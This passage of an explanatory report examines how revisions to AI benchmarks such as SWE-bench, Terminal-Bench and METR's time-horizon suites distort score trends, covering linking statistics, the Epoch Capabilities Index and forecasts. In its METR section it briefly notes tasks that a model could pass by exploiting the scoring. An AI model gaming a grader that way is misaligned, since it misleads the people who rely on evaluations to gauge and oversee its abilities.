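| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% | 51.4% | 51.6% |

GPT-5.4 is seven points ahead of Opus 4.6 on Scale AI's leaderboard, but CAIS ranks Opus 4.6 higher. Scale AI's score for GPT-5.4 is also higher than OpenAI's own, so developers do not always report the highest number. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the use of different scaffolds. In CAIS's tests, GPT-5 scored 25 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2.

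### Tasks chosen to be hard

Even if every evaluator had used the same setup, the fall from 70% would not be evidence of the pace of progress. A new benchmark is useful only if current models fail most of it, so its makers choose tasks accordingly. Terminal-Bench's call for contributions to version 3.0 set a target for the best models to solve at most 30% of the tasks at release. The starting score mainly reflects how well the makers hit such a target.

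The steep climb in scores after a new benchmark replaces an old one is not evidence of faster progress. Models near the top of the old benchmark have few failures left to fix, while many tasks on the new one are just beyond their reach, so the same improvement adds far more points there.

### Terminal-Bench from 1.0 to 4.0

The Terminal-Bench team has released five versions in 15 months, some of them repairs and others replacements.

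| Version | Released | Tasks | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 at launch | First release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder tasks with more checking |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Repairs to 28 tasks |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | A new task set covering more kinds of work |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 8 tasks removed, 19 repaired, longer time limits |

*Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) gives two reasons for replacing the first version of Terminal-Bench: models were improving, and users had found faulty tasks. One task required downloading a YouTube video, and a solution could work one day and fail the next because YouTube kept changing its defenses against bots. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* adds that the makers dropped easier tasks and aimed to keep leading models' scores below 50%.

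One task repaired in version 2.1 had asked for a query in PostgreSQL, while its tests expected Spark SQL, a different database language. Buchanan and colleagues compared 19 agents on versions 2.0 and 2.1. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order).

Version 3.0 changed scores much more. Its tasks include designing computer chips, editing musical scores and writing formal proofs. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0. According to Snorkel AI's page on the benchmark, the new task set was previously called Frontier-Bench. Readers would have been less likely to compare the two results if it had kept that name.

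A month later, version 4.0 changed scores again, by different amounts for different models. On a Terminal-Bench leaderboard hosted by Snorkel AI, Fable 5 rose from 33.8% to 44.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 34.4% to 37.3%, and Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 14.6% to 12.4%. The removal of eight tasks can explain little of Fable 5's gain. According to Terminal-Bench, two of the eight were so easy that all the latest models solved them every time. Even if Fable 5 had failed the other six, removing all eight would have raised its score by only one point. The other ten or so points must come from the repairs, the longer time limits and chance.

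Removing tasks once every model solves them keeps a benchmark difficult, but it also holds scores down. If maintainers kept replacing solved tasks with harder ones, the best score could stay near 50% for years while models improved greatly. To show that improvement, a chart of the scores needs a correction for each version change.

### Linking through shared models

Test makers have long had a similar problem when students take different exams. They developed item-response theory, a set of statistical methods for jointly estimating people's ability and the difficulty of questions. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains how it applies to AI models and tasks.

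The theory uses log-odds in place of percentages. A model that solves 80% of its tasks has odds of success of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. A score of 50% corresponds to log-odds of zero, and lower scores give negative numbers. If *p* is the probability of success, then

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* × (ability − difficulty)

The slope *a* determines how quickly success becomes more likely as ability rises. The formula describes a single task, but evaluators who have only total scores can treat a whole benchmark as one task, and *a* then depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a benchmark whose tasks are about equally hard separates models well, but only in a narrow range of ability. Such a benchmark has a large *a*. A wider mix of easy and hard tasks lowers *a* and widens the range.

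Suppose two versions of a benchmark have the same *a*. Subtracting a model's log-odds on the new version from its log-odds on the old one gives

offset = *a* × (difficulty of new version − difficulty of old version)

The model's ability cancels out, so the offset should be the same for every model. Running one model on both versions is enough to estimate it, though more models give a better estimate.

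For example, a model scores 80% on the old version and 23% on the new one. Its log-odds are 1.386 and −1.208, so the offset is 2.59. A later model, which nobody has run on the old version, scores 59% on the new one, or log-odds of 0.364. Adding the offset gives 2.96, which corresponds to about 95% on the old version. If the versions have 500 and 731 tasks, sampling error alone gives this estimate a 95% interval from about 93% to 96%.

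The same offset shows how a change of benchmark can imitate a change of pace. Each of these four models is better than the one before by the same amount, 0.79 units of log-odds:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 80% | 23% |
| Second model | 90% | 40% |
| Third model | 95% | 59% |
| Fourth model | 98% | 76% |

Scores rise by 10, 5 and 3 points on the old version, which looks like a slowdown, but by 17, 19 and 17 points on the new one. A chart that switches versions after the first model shows a fall of 57 points and then rapid growth, even though the models improved steadily.

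### Two links with real scores

Verified and Pro share enough models to test the formula. Here, the Verified scores are the mini-SWE-agent results under the original tests that Yu, Cao and colleagues re-graded, and the Pro scores are from Scale AI's 50-turn runs:

| Model | Verified | Pro, 50 turns | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 4.9% | 1.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 13.5% | 2.00 |
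| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.8% | 17.6% | 2.15 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 23.3% | 1.81 |

The formula works well in this case. The four offsets differ by no more than chance could explain, even though GPT-4o is far weaker than the other models.

However, the offset depends heavily on how Scale AI ran the models. With 250 turns, Sonnet 4's offset is only 0.90, so the limits caused more than half of the apparent difference in difficulty between the two benchmarks, at least for this model. For Fable 5, a later model, a score of 80.3% on Pro corresponds to about 97% on Verified with the average of the four offsets, but about 91% with Sonnet 4's 250-turn offset. The lower figure is probably more accurate, since a company has little reason to limit its own model to 50 turns, but Anthropic's setup may differ from both of Scale AI's.

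The link between Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 3.0 is less regular. Terminal-Bench gives scores on both versions for six models:

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% | 2.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% | 2.64 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% | 2.63 |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% | 2.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% | 2.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% | 2.93 |

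The offset tends to be smaller for stronger models, which suggests that the two versions have different slopes. In log-odds, version 3.0 spreads these models about twice as far apart as version 2.1. An evaluator can allow for this by fitting a straight line to the six pairs:

log-odds on 2.1 = 1.95 + 0.46 × log-odds on 3.0

Claude Opus 5 scored 42.7% on version 3.0. The line converts this to about 86% on version 2.1, while the average offset of 2.70 gives 92%. The predicted failure rates are therefore 14% and 8%. Six models on fewer than 100 tasks are too little evidence to tell which conversion is right.

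### Linking through shared tasks

When nobody can run the old model again, evaluators can use tasks that both versions share to anchor the new scale to the old one. Terminal-Bench 2.1 left 61 of its 89 tasks unchanged, and SWE-Bench Pro V2 left 251 of its 642 unchanged.

In an invented example, a benchmark has 100 tasks, and the maintainers rewrite 40 of them. The old model was tested only before the revision and the new model only after it:

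| | 60 unchanged tasks | 40 other tasks | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, before the revision | 30 solved (50%) | 15 solved | 45% |
| New model, after the revision | 42 solved (70%) | 32 solved (80%) | 74% |

The new model leads the old one by 0.85 log-odds on the unchanged tasks. Subtracting this from the new model's log-odds of 1.39 on the rewritten tasks gives 0.54, so the old model would probably have solved about 63% of them, or 25 tasks. Adding its 30 passes on the unchanged tasks would give it a score of about 55% on the new version. The improvement is therefore about 19 points, rather than the 29-point difference between the published scores.

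This method requires published results for each task, and both the task text and the test conditions must stay the same. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, 47 of the 66 tasks were not repaired, but every task now has an eight-hour limit. An old model may have failed one of those 47 only because it ran out of time. Pro V2 has a new verifier and blocks internet access, so old results on its 251 unchanged tasks are not directly comparable either. Evaluators can run the new verifier on saved patches, but those patches don't show what the model would have done without the internet.

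The unchanged tasks may also be unrepresentative. Maintainers mostly rewrite tasks that good models fail, so the rest tend to be easier. If two models each solve 98% of an anchor of 251 unchanged tasks, each fails only about five, so the estimated difference between them depends on a few runs.

### What breaks a link

Broken tasks distort the old scale near its top. If 16.4% of the old version's tasks are broken, which was OpenAI's count for Verified, and no model can pass them, the highest possible score is 83.6%, below the 95% that the illustration above gave the later model. The first model's 80% would then mean that it solved 95.7% of the sound tasks, so the offset between those tasks and the new version would be 4.31 instead of 2.59. The later model would solve 99% of the sound tasks and score 83% on the old version. In practice, the newest models pass many of Verified's broken tasks,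 so the ceiling has risen over time, and a fixed offset cannot account for that. Pro also has broken tasks, which distort the new scale.

Contamination of the old tasks makes the offset too large. If five of the first model's 80 points came from remembered fixes, its score without them would be 75% and the offset would be 2.31. The later model's equivalent score on the old version would drop from 95.1% to 93.5%, which raises its predicted failure rate by about a third. Models also differ in how many fixes they remember, so two equally able shared models can give different offsets.

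A new benchmark often tests a different mix of skills from the old one. All of SWE-bench Verified's tasks are in Python, while SWE-bench Pro also has tasks in Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. A change of benchmark can also change the order of the models. Grok 4.5 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but three points lower than it on version 3.0. Adding the same number of points to every old score can't reproduce that change, because it leaves the models in the same order. Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank the models they share and found an average rank correlation of 0.73, so the rankings are similar but far from identical.

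Finally, too few models may have scores on both versions. Companies withdraw old models, and evaluators rarely pay to re-run the ones that remain. The six models that link Terminal-Bench 2.1 to 3.0 all came out between May and July 2026 and scored between 74% and 84% on the older version, so they provide no evidence on whether the link holds for a 2025 model that scored 40%. Maintainers could avoid this by running a range of weak and strong models on both versions before the weak ones are withdrawn.

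### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Two benchmarks with few models in common can still be linked through other benchmarks. If some models have scores on A and B, and others on B and C, then B connects A to C. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used this method to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. The benchmarks include SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, along with tests of mathematics, general knowledge and writing. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which now draws on 41 benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Overview*).

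The method applies the formula above to total scores and gives each benchmark its own difficulty and slope. It then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce 1,324 published scores. To make sure the benchmarks overlap, Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer of them.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty, for example, changes none of the predicted scores. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 points and GPT-5 to 150, and the plan is roughly to keep those values as new benchmarks are added.

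On the original scale, the ability of the best models rose by 0.55 units per year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On the public index, Epoch AI found a rise of 14 points per year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The fit does not use release dates, so the method does not assume steady growth.

A revised benchmark can enter the calculation as a new one with its own difficulty and slope, linked to the old version by models tested on both. This works only if the two versions have different names. Epoch AI's data, for example, lists the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath with a date, as "FrontierMath-2025-02-28-Private". If maintainers repair a benchmark without renaming it, the calculation fits one curve to both versions, and models tested after the repair appear more able than they are.

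Separate entries also have a drawback. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar parts doubles its weight, so listing Verified and a repaired version of it side by side would count much the same skills twice. Changes of scaffold are harder to separate, because the researchers used the highest score when a model had results from several setups. A better scaffold therefore raises the estimates only for models that someone has re-run with it.

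Ho and colleagues tested how much their results depend on such choices:

- They removed a random selection of benchmarks 100 times. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64.
- Using a different benchmark to fix the scale changed the estimated abilities very little.
- Replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% gave an equally good fit.
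- Including sparse data from before 2023 lowered the growth rate to 0.42 units a year.
- Models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that AI companies report in their announcements than on other benchmarks. That is about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The random removals are the most relevant test for version drift. They suggest that a faulty revision of one benchmark would barely affect the overall trend, but they would not reveal an error that most benchmarks share. If better scaffolds or leaked answers raise scores almost everywhere, every random selection of benchmarks will show the same inflated growth.

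A single number also hides how a model's ability differs across kinds of work. On Verified, the fitted curve predicted too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can tell where a photo was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that Google and Anthropic have concentrated on different skills. The index is therefore more useful for tracking broad trends than for estimating how well a particular model writes code.

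Epoch AI has also revised the index itself, replacing the original fitting procedure with a Bayesian one that builds uncertainty into the estimates. Its *Domain-specific ECI* still uses the earlier procedure to estimate models' abilities in separate fields, and Epoch AI warns that those values cannot show long-term trends. Anyone who quotes an ECI score should therefore give the date and the edition.

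Nguyen and Fithian identify a further trade-off between what a scale can include and how easily readers can interpret it. The index can include almost any benchmark because its points have no meaning outside the scale, but a reader cannot tell from a score of 150 what a model can do. METR's time horizon is easier to interpret because it is measured in human working time, but METR can use only tasks for which it can measure or estimate that time.

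## One trend line through three task suites: METR's time horizon

METR has measured its time-horizon trend on three task suites in less than two years. The headline doubling time was about seven months with the first suite, TH1 (March 2025), 131 days (about 4.3 months) with TH1.1 (January 2026) and 3.6 months with TH2 (November 2026). AI progress did speed up, but the three figures also cover different years and tasks. When METR moved from TH1 to TH1.1, its time-horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the model had not changed.

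### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed the time horizon as a way to express AI systems' abilities in human terms. METR therefore needs to know how long each task takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity who have about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models and work as fast as they can.

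The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so one very slow attempt counts for less than in an ordinary average. For example, attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours instead of two and a half. People typically make about four attempts at each task. Nguyen and Fithian report that for 29% of the tasks in TH1.1, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

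The contractors have never seen the project before, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the code would probably be faster.

Each model attempts every task several times, usually six to eight, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

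Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model's probability of success is 50%. This is the curve from item-response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty.

For a model with a time horizon of 60 minutes and a *β* of 0.6, the curve predicts a 70% success rate on 15-minute tasks and 30% on four-hour tasks. METR also reports an 80% time horizon, *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), which is six minutes for this model.

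Some tasks are variants of one another, and METR reduces their influence by dividing each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Each task in a family of 16 counts a quarter as much as a task with no variants.

A model with a time horizon of two hours may consistently pass some two-hour tasks and consistently fail others, rather than having an even chance at each. GPT-5's horizon on the first suite was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. Across all models, Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of sets of repeated runs, every run had the same outcome. If the runs were independent, METR's type of curve would predict about 60%. Running a model again on the same task therefore adds little information, and precision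 depends mainly on the number of tasks.

METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fits a straight trend line, whose slope gives the doubling time. METR calculates the horizons without using release dates, so the method does not force the points to lie on a line.

### From 170 tasks to 228

For TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks to the original 170, removed 15 and changed 53. Of the 53, it edited just the definitions of 27, just the human times of 13, and both for the other 13. The remaining 102 original tasks were unchanged and make up 45% of the new suite.

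All the new tasks came from HCAST, a collection that supplies 157 of the 228 tasks. They had passed METR's quality checks since the original study. Most removals and edits dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring, or tasks that a model could pass by exploiting the scoring. Corrections to human times affect the trend in a way that has no parallel in SWE-bench. If METR changes a task's human time from four hours to two, a model that solves it gets a lower time horizon for the same work.

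METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1. These are some of the results in minutes, with 95% intervals in parentheses:

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
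| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Almost all the new estimates lie within the old intervals. The exception in this table is GPT-4 1106, whose new estimate is just below its old lower bound.

METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to chance, and only a small share to its switch from Vivaria to Inspect software. The result for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 supports this, because its horizon fell by 35% on the new tasks even though METR still ran it in Vivaria.

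These revisions steepen the trend, mostly because the older models' estimates fell. From GPT-4 1106 to Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon grew 34-fold on TH1 and 89-fold on TH1.1. The difference is about 1.4 doublings, of which 1.2 come from the lower estimate for GPT-4 1106 and 0.15 from the higher estimate for Opus 4.5. Measured from the March 2023 version of GPT-4, growth was 54-fold on TH1 and 91-fold on TH1.1, and four fifths of the extra growth comes from that model's lower estimate.

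### Why the long trend stayed at 196 days

METR calculated the doubling time over three periods, here in days with 95% intervals where it gives them:

| Period | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 (162–223) | 196 (joined trend) |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The revision shortened the two more recent doubling times by about a fifth but left the long-run one the same. This is possible because METR did not re-run any model from before 2023. Running GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required major changes to the scaffold, so METR kept their TH1 estimates and combined them with the new estimates for later models.

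The start of the long trend line is therefore fixed, and its end hardly moved, because Opus 4.5's estimate rose by only 11%. At 196 days per doubling, the time horizon doubled about twelve and a half times between early 2019 and late 2025, and an 11% increase adds only 0.15 of a doubling. The middle of the line changed because GPT-4's estimates fell. Growth now appears slower before 2023 and faster afterward, with nearly the same average. METR noticed that the joined points fit a straight line slightly less well.

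The match at 196 days is weak evidence that the long trend is robust, because the two versions share some data. Re-running the oldest models might not have changed much, since they can solve only the easiest tasks and none of the 73 additions came from the separate set of very short tasks that METR wrote for the first study.

METR describes progress since 2023 as "20% more rapid" under TH1.1. That figure is the rounded reduction in the doubling time, which fell by 21%, from 165.3 to 130.8 days. The growth rate is inversely proportional to the doubling time, so it rose by 26% (165.3 / 130.8 = 1.26). The time horizon grows 4.6-fold each year at the older doubling time and 6.9-fold at the newer one.

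The new figure of 131 days is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211, but METR cautions that this is not very reassuring, because the interval shows how far the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks. TH1 and TH1.1 share many tasks, so their results should agree more closely than results from two separate sets would. The sets of models also differ somewhat, with 17 record-holding models in TH1 and 11 in TH1.1.

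METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. If so, the two suites measure slightly different trends, and neither doubling time corrects the other.

### The mistake in the curve fitting

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected an error in its curve-fitting software that was unrelated to the tasks. The software had been fitting each curve with regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme parameter values. The penalty grew with *β*², so it favored shallow curves.

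This raises the estimates for strong models. Suppose a model solves 80% of one-hour tasks and there are few longer tasks to test it on. A curve through that point with a *β* of 0.7 reaches 50% at 7.2 hours, while a shallower one with a *β* of 0.6 reaches it at 10.1 hours. For weak models, whose 50% point is at the short end of the suite, the error tended to lower the estimate, so overall it exaggerated growth.

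The correction reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones, according to a METR research note. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.0, and that the corrected doubling time since 2023 was about 129 days. METR had added several models in February, so the change from January's 131 days can't be attributed to the correction alone.

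Even without the penalty, the choice of curve affects the estimated horizon. The curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, so the few times real models do fail one make the fitted curve shallower. In its note, METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. This can only improve its record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. METR (2026) pointed out in January that a model can also get a lower 80% horizon by doing better on tasks it usually fails.

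The research note describes about ten other ways of fitting the data. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The version that best predicted results on unseen task families uses one slope for all models, which suggests METR's data are too noisy to estimate a separate slope for each.

### Why TH1.1 ran out at 16 hours

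TH1.1 has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14 in TH1, but none that take over 30 hours. METR had timings of people completing only five of the 31, one fewer than in TH1, and estimated the rest. The additional long tasks still made the results more precise. The upper bound on Opus 4.5's time horizon was 4.4 times the estimate on TH1 and 2.3 times the estimate on TH1.1.

But by February 2026, METR (2026) was calling the new suite "nearly saturated" in a progress report. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Its time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

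The interval is so wide because the suite has few tasks that Opus 4.6 usually fails. To find a 50% point, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than it. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, the 50% point depends on how the curve continues beyond the data. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

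Even below that limit, a handful of tasks can have a large effect on a model's horizon. About 15% of TH1.1 is public, and a model might have seen those tasks in training. In a research note, METR recalculated the horizons without the public tasks. Most changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that contributes only five tasks. Opus 4.5 passed four of these in 0% to 50% of its runs, while Opus 4.6 passed them in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Opus 4.6 is also strong on similar optimization problems elsewhere, so METR suspects the result mainly reflects how few long tasks there are.

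### TH2 and tasks that last a week

METR announced its next update on November 20, 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended work.

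*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is an acceleration compared with some earlier figures but not others. It is about 110 days, much shorter than the original 196 days and shorter than the TH1.1 figure of 131 days since 2023, but longer than the TH1.1 figure of 89 days since 2024. Both news articles say that the original plot showed a doubling every four months, which is close to the TH1.1 figure since 2023, but METR's original figure, from March 2025, was seven months. Using four months as the baseline makes the trend look steady, even though progress is nearly twice as fast when 3.6 months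 is compared with seven.

Horizons from different suites are also hard to compare. If a working week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 3.3 times the 12 hours that METR estimated for Opus 4.6 on TH1.1, or 1.7 doublings. But the move from TH1 to TH1.1 alone raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%, or 0.6 of a doubling. A shift of the same size between TH1.1 and TH2 would account for more than a third of the apparent gain. Measuring that shift requires results from the same models on both suites.

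Human time may also mean something different for longer tasks. METR counts a task as long only if people can't easily split it into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour math problems are not a thousand-hour task. Cotra argues that few software projects meet this condition once they take a month or more. People can divide a month-long project into pieces such as a checkout page and an inventory system, but fixing a single bug is hard to divide because each step depends on the one before. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, a model that reliably completes two-week tasks might be able to keep making progress on much larger projects. An increase from two weeks to four would then be a smaller advance than an increase from one hour to two. This argument holds only in part, because Cotra expects that dividing up the work will itself often be a long and difficult task.

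METR also tested models on work that a program cannot grade. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The trend in verifiable tasks may therefore not carry over to work that depends on judgment, even in AI research.

### Between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that equal ratios of human time represent equal increases in difficulty, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is as large a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on TH1.1 with results from 26 models. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a curve that can bend but never slopes downward. They also estimated each task's difficulty from its human time, its task family and how the models did on it.

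Difficulty rises steadily with the time a task takes a human over most of the range, but it barely changes between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do 3-minute tasks therefore needs only a little more ability to do many 30-minute tasks. Going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks is much harder.

Nguyen and Fithian predicted results for task families they had left out of the fitting, to check that the bend was not just a better fit to the same data. Their two models beat the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from AI systems with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of these systems, the new estimate was outside METR's original 95% interval.

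METR's two estimates for GPT-4 1106, 8.5 and 3.6 minutes, both fall in the flat region. Tasks of these two lengths are about equally hard for AI systems, so the results provide little evidence about which estimate is right. Yet the change from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes accounts for most of the additional growth between GPT-4 1106 and Opus 4.5.

METR's plot may show growth in AI ability more accurately than it shows the length of task a given model can do. Besides time horizons, Nguyen and Fithian's method gives each AI system an ability score that is not expressed in human time. After rescaling, these scores are almost identical to METR's time horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons are. The straight-line method was accurate enough over the whole suite to rank the systems and estimate the gaps between them well, even where it converted ability into minutes badly.

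The two researchers also warn that the slope of the relationship could change again beyond 30 hours. If it were flat among week-long tasks, horizons could jump with little real improvement, and if it were steep, progress would appear to stall, but METR's usual fit would not show either change.

### Errors in the human times

METR treats each task's human time as exact, although people differ widely in speed. In a research note, METR estimates that 80% of single attempts are within a factor of three of the task's true time, and that 80% of estimates by researchers and experts are within a factor of four.

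In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a November post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. Their intervals became 14% wider, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

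METR averages only the times from successful human attempts, but someone who gives up on a task would often have needed longer than those who finished. Accounting for the failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%.

The doubling time is more stable because it depends only on the ratios between horizons. If every estimate of how long humans take is half the true value, every horizon is also halved, and the line on the logarithmic chart moves down without changing its slope. The slope can change only if the percentage error varies with task length.

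One such error, which ErnestScribbler raised but did not have the data to test, is that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for short tasks, and true growth would be faster than measured. If this halved the recorded human times around Opus 4.5's horizon but left those around GPT-4's unchanged, true growth from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 would be 7.5 doublings instead of 6.5, and the doubling time would be 13% shorter.

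Random errors probably have the opposite effect. Some of the longest recorded times are probably too long by chance, which inflates the horizons of the best models. In a research note, METR simulated adding more noise to the human times and extrapolated backward to a suite with none. The result suggests that correcting for the noise would lower the horizons of leading models by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. Lowering Opus 4.5's horizon by 30% and leaving GPT-4's unchanged would lengthen the doubling time by about 9%.

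### What survives a change of suite

An error in a time horizon can be converted into calendar time by asking how long the trend takes to cover the same distance. At 131 days per doubling:

| Source of the change | Effect on the horizon | Equivalent time on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| METR's March correction, recent models | up to −20% | 42 days |
| Other success curves, recent models | up to −35% | 81 days |
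| GPT-5, from TH1 to TH1.1 | +55% | 83 days |
| Opus 4.6 without the public tasks | −40% | 97 days |
| Systematic error in human times | × or ÷ 2.3 | 157 days |
| GPT-4 1106, from TH1 to TH1.1 | −57% | 162 days |

Each of these is less than half a year of progress. They are small compared with the 6.5 doublings between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, so the rapid growth in time horizons does not depend on the choice of suite. But many are larger than the differences between models released a few months apart.

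Mixing suites can therefore reverse a comparison. On TH1, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 173 minutes, 25% longer than GPT-5's 138. Of these two models, METR's January release gave a TH1.1 estimate only for GPT-5, which rose to 214 minutes. A chart using each model's latest estimate at that point would have shown the newer GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 19% behind GPT-5.

The finding that growth has sped up also holds on both of the first two suites. On each, the doubling time is shorter since 2023 than over the whole period, and shorter still since 2024. The size of the speed-up is less certain. The doubling time since 2023 is 16% shorter than the long-run figure on TH1 and 33% shorter on TH1.1, and most of that difference comes from a gap of a few minutes between the two suites' estimates for GPT-4.

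## Forecasts and safety thresholds that rest on benchmark trends

Forecasters extend METR's trend to estimate when AI systems will be able to complete tasks that take a person a month. Others predict the best score that any system will reach on a benchmark by a certain date. AI companies also use benchmark results when they decide what safeguards a model needs. Revising a benchmark can change the outcome in all three cases.

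### The forecast of 85% by mid-2025

In AI 2027, a scenario published on April 3, 2025, the leading AI company has a fully self-improving AI by June 2027. A footnote contains a prediction that readers could soon check: "We forecast that mid-2025 agents will score 85% on SWEBench-Verified."

The forum post *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) checked the forecast in mid-July. The record had risen from about 65% when the scenario came out to 75%, half the predicted gain. A co-author of AI 2027 mostly agreed but explained that "mid-2025" had meant the end of August. In August, GPT-5 scored 74.9% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 74.5%, both still about ten points short.

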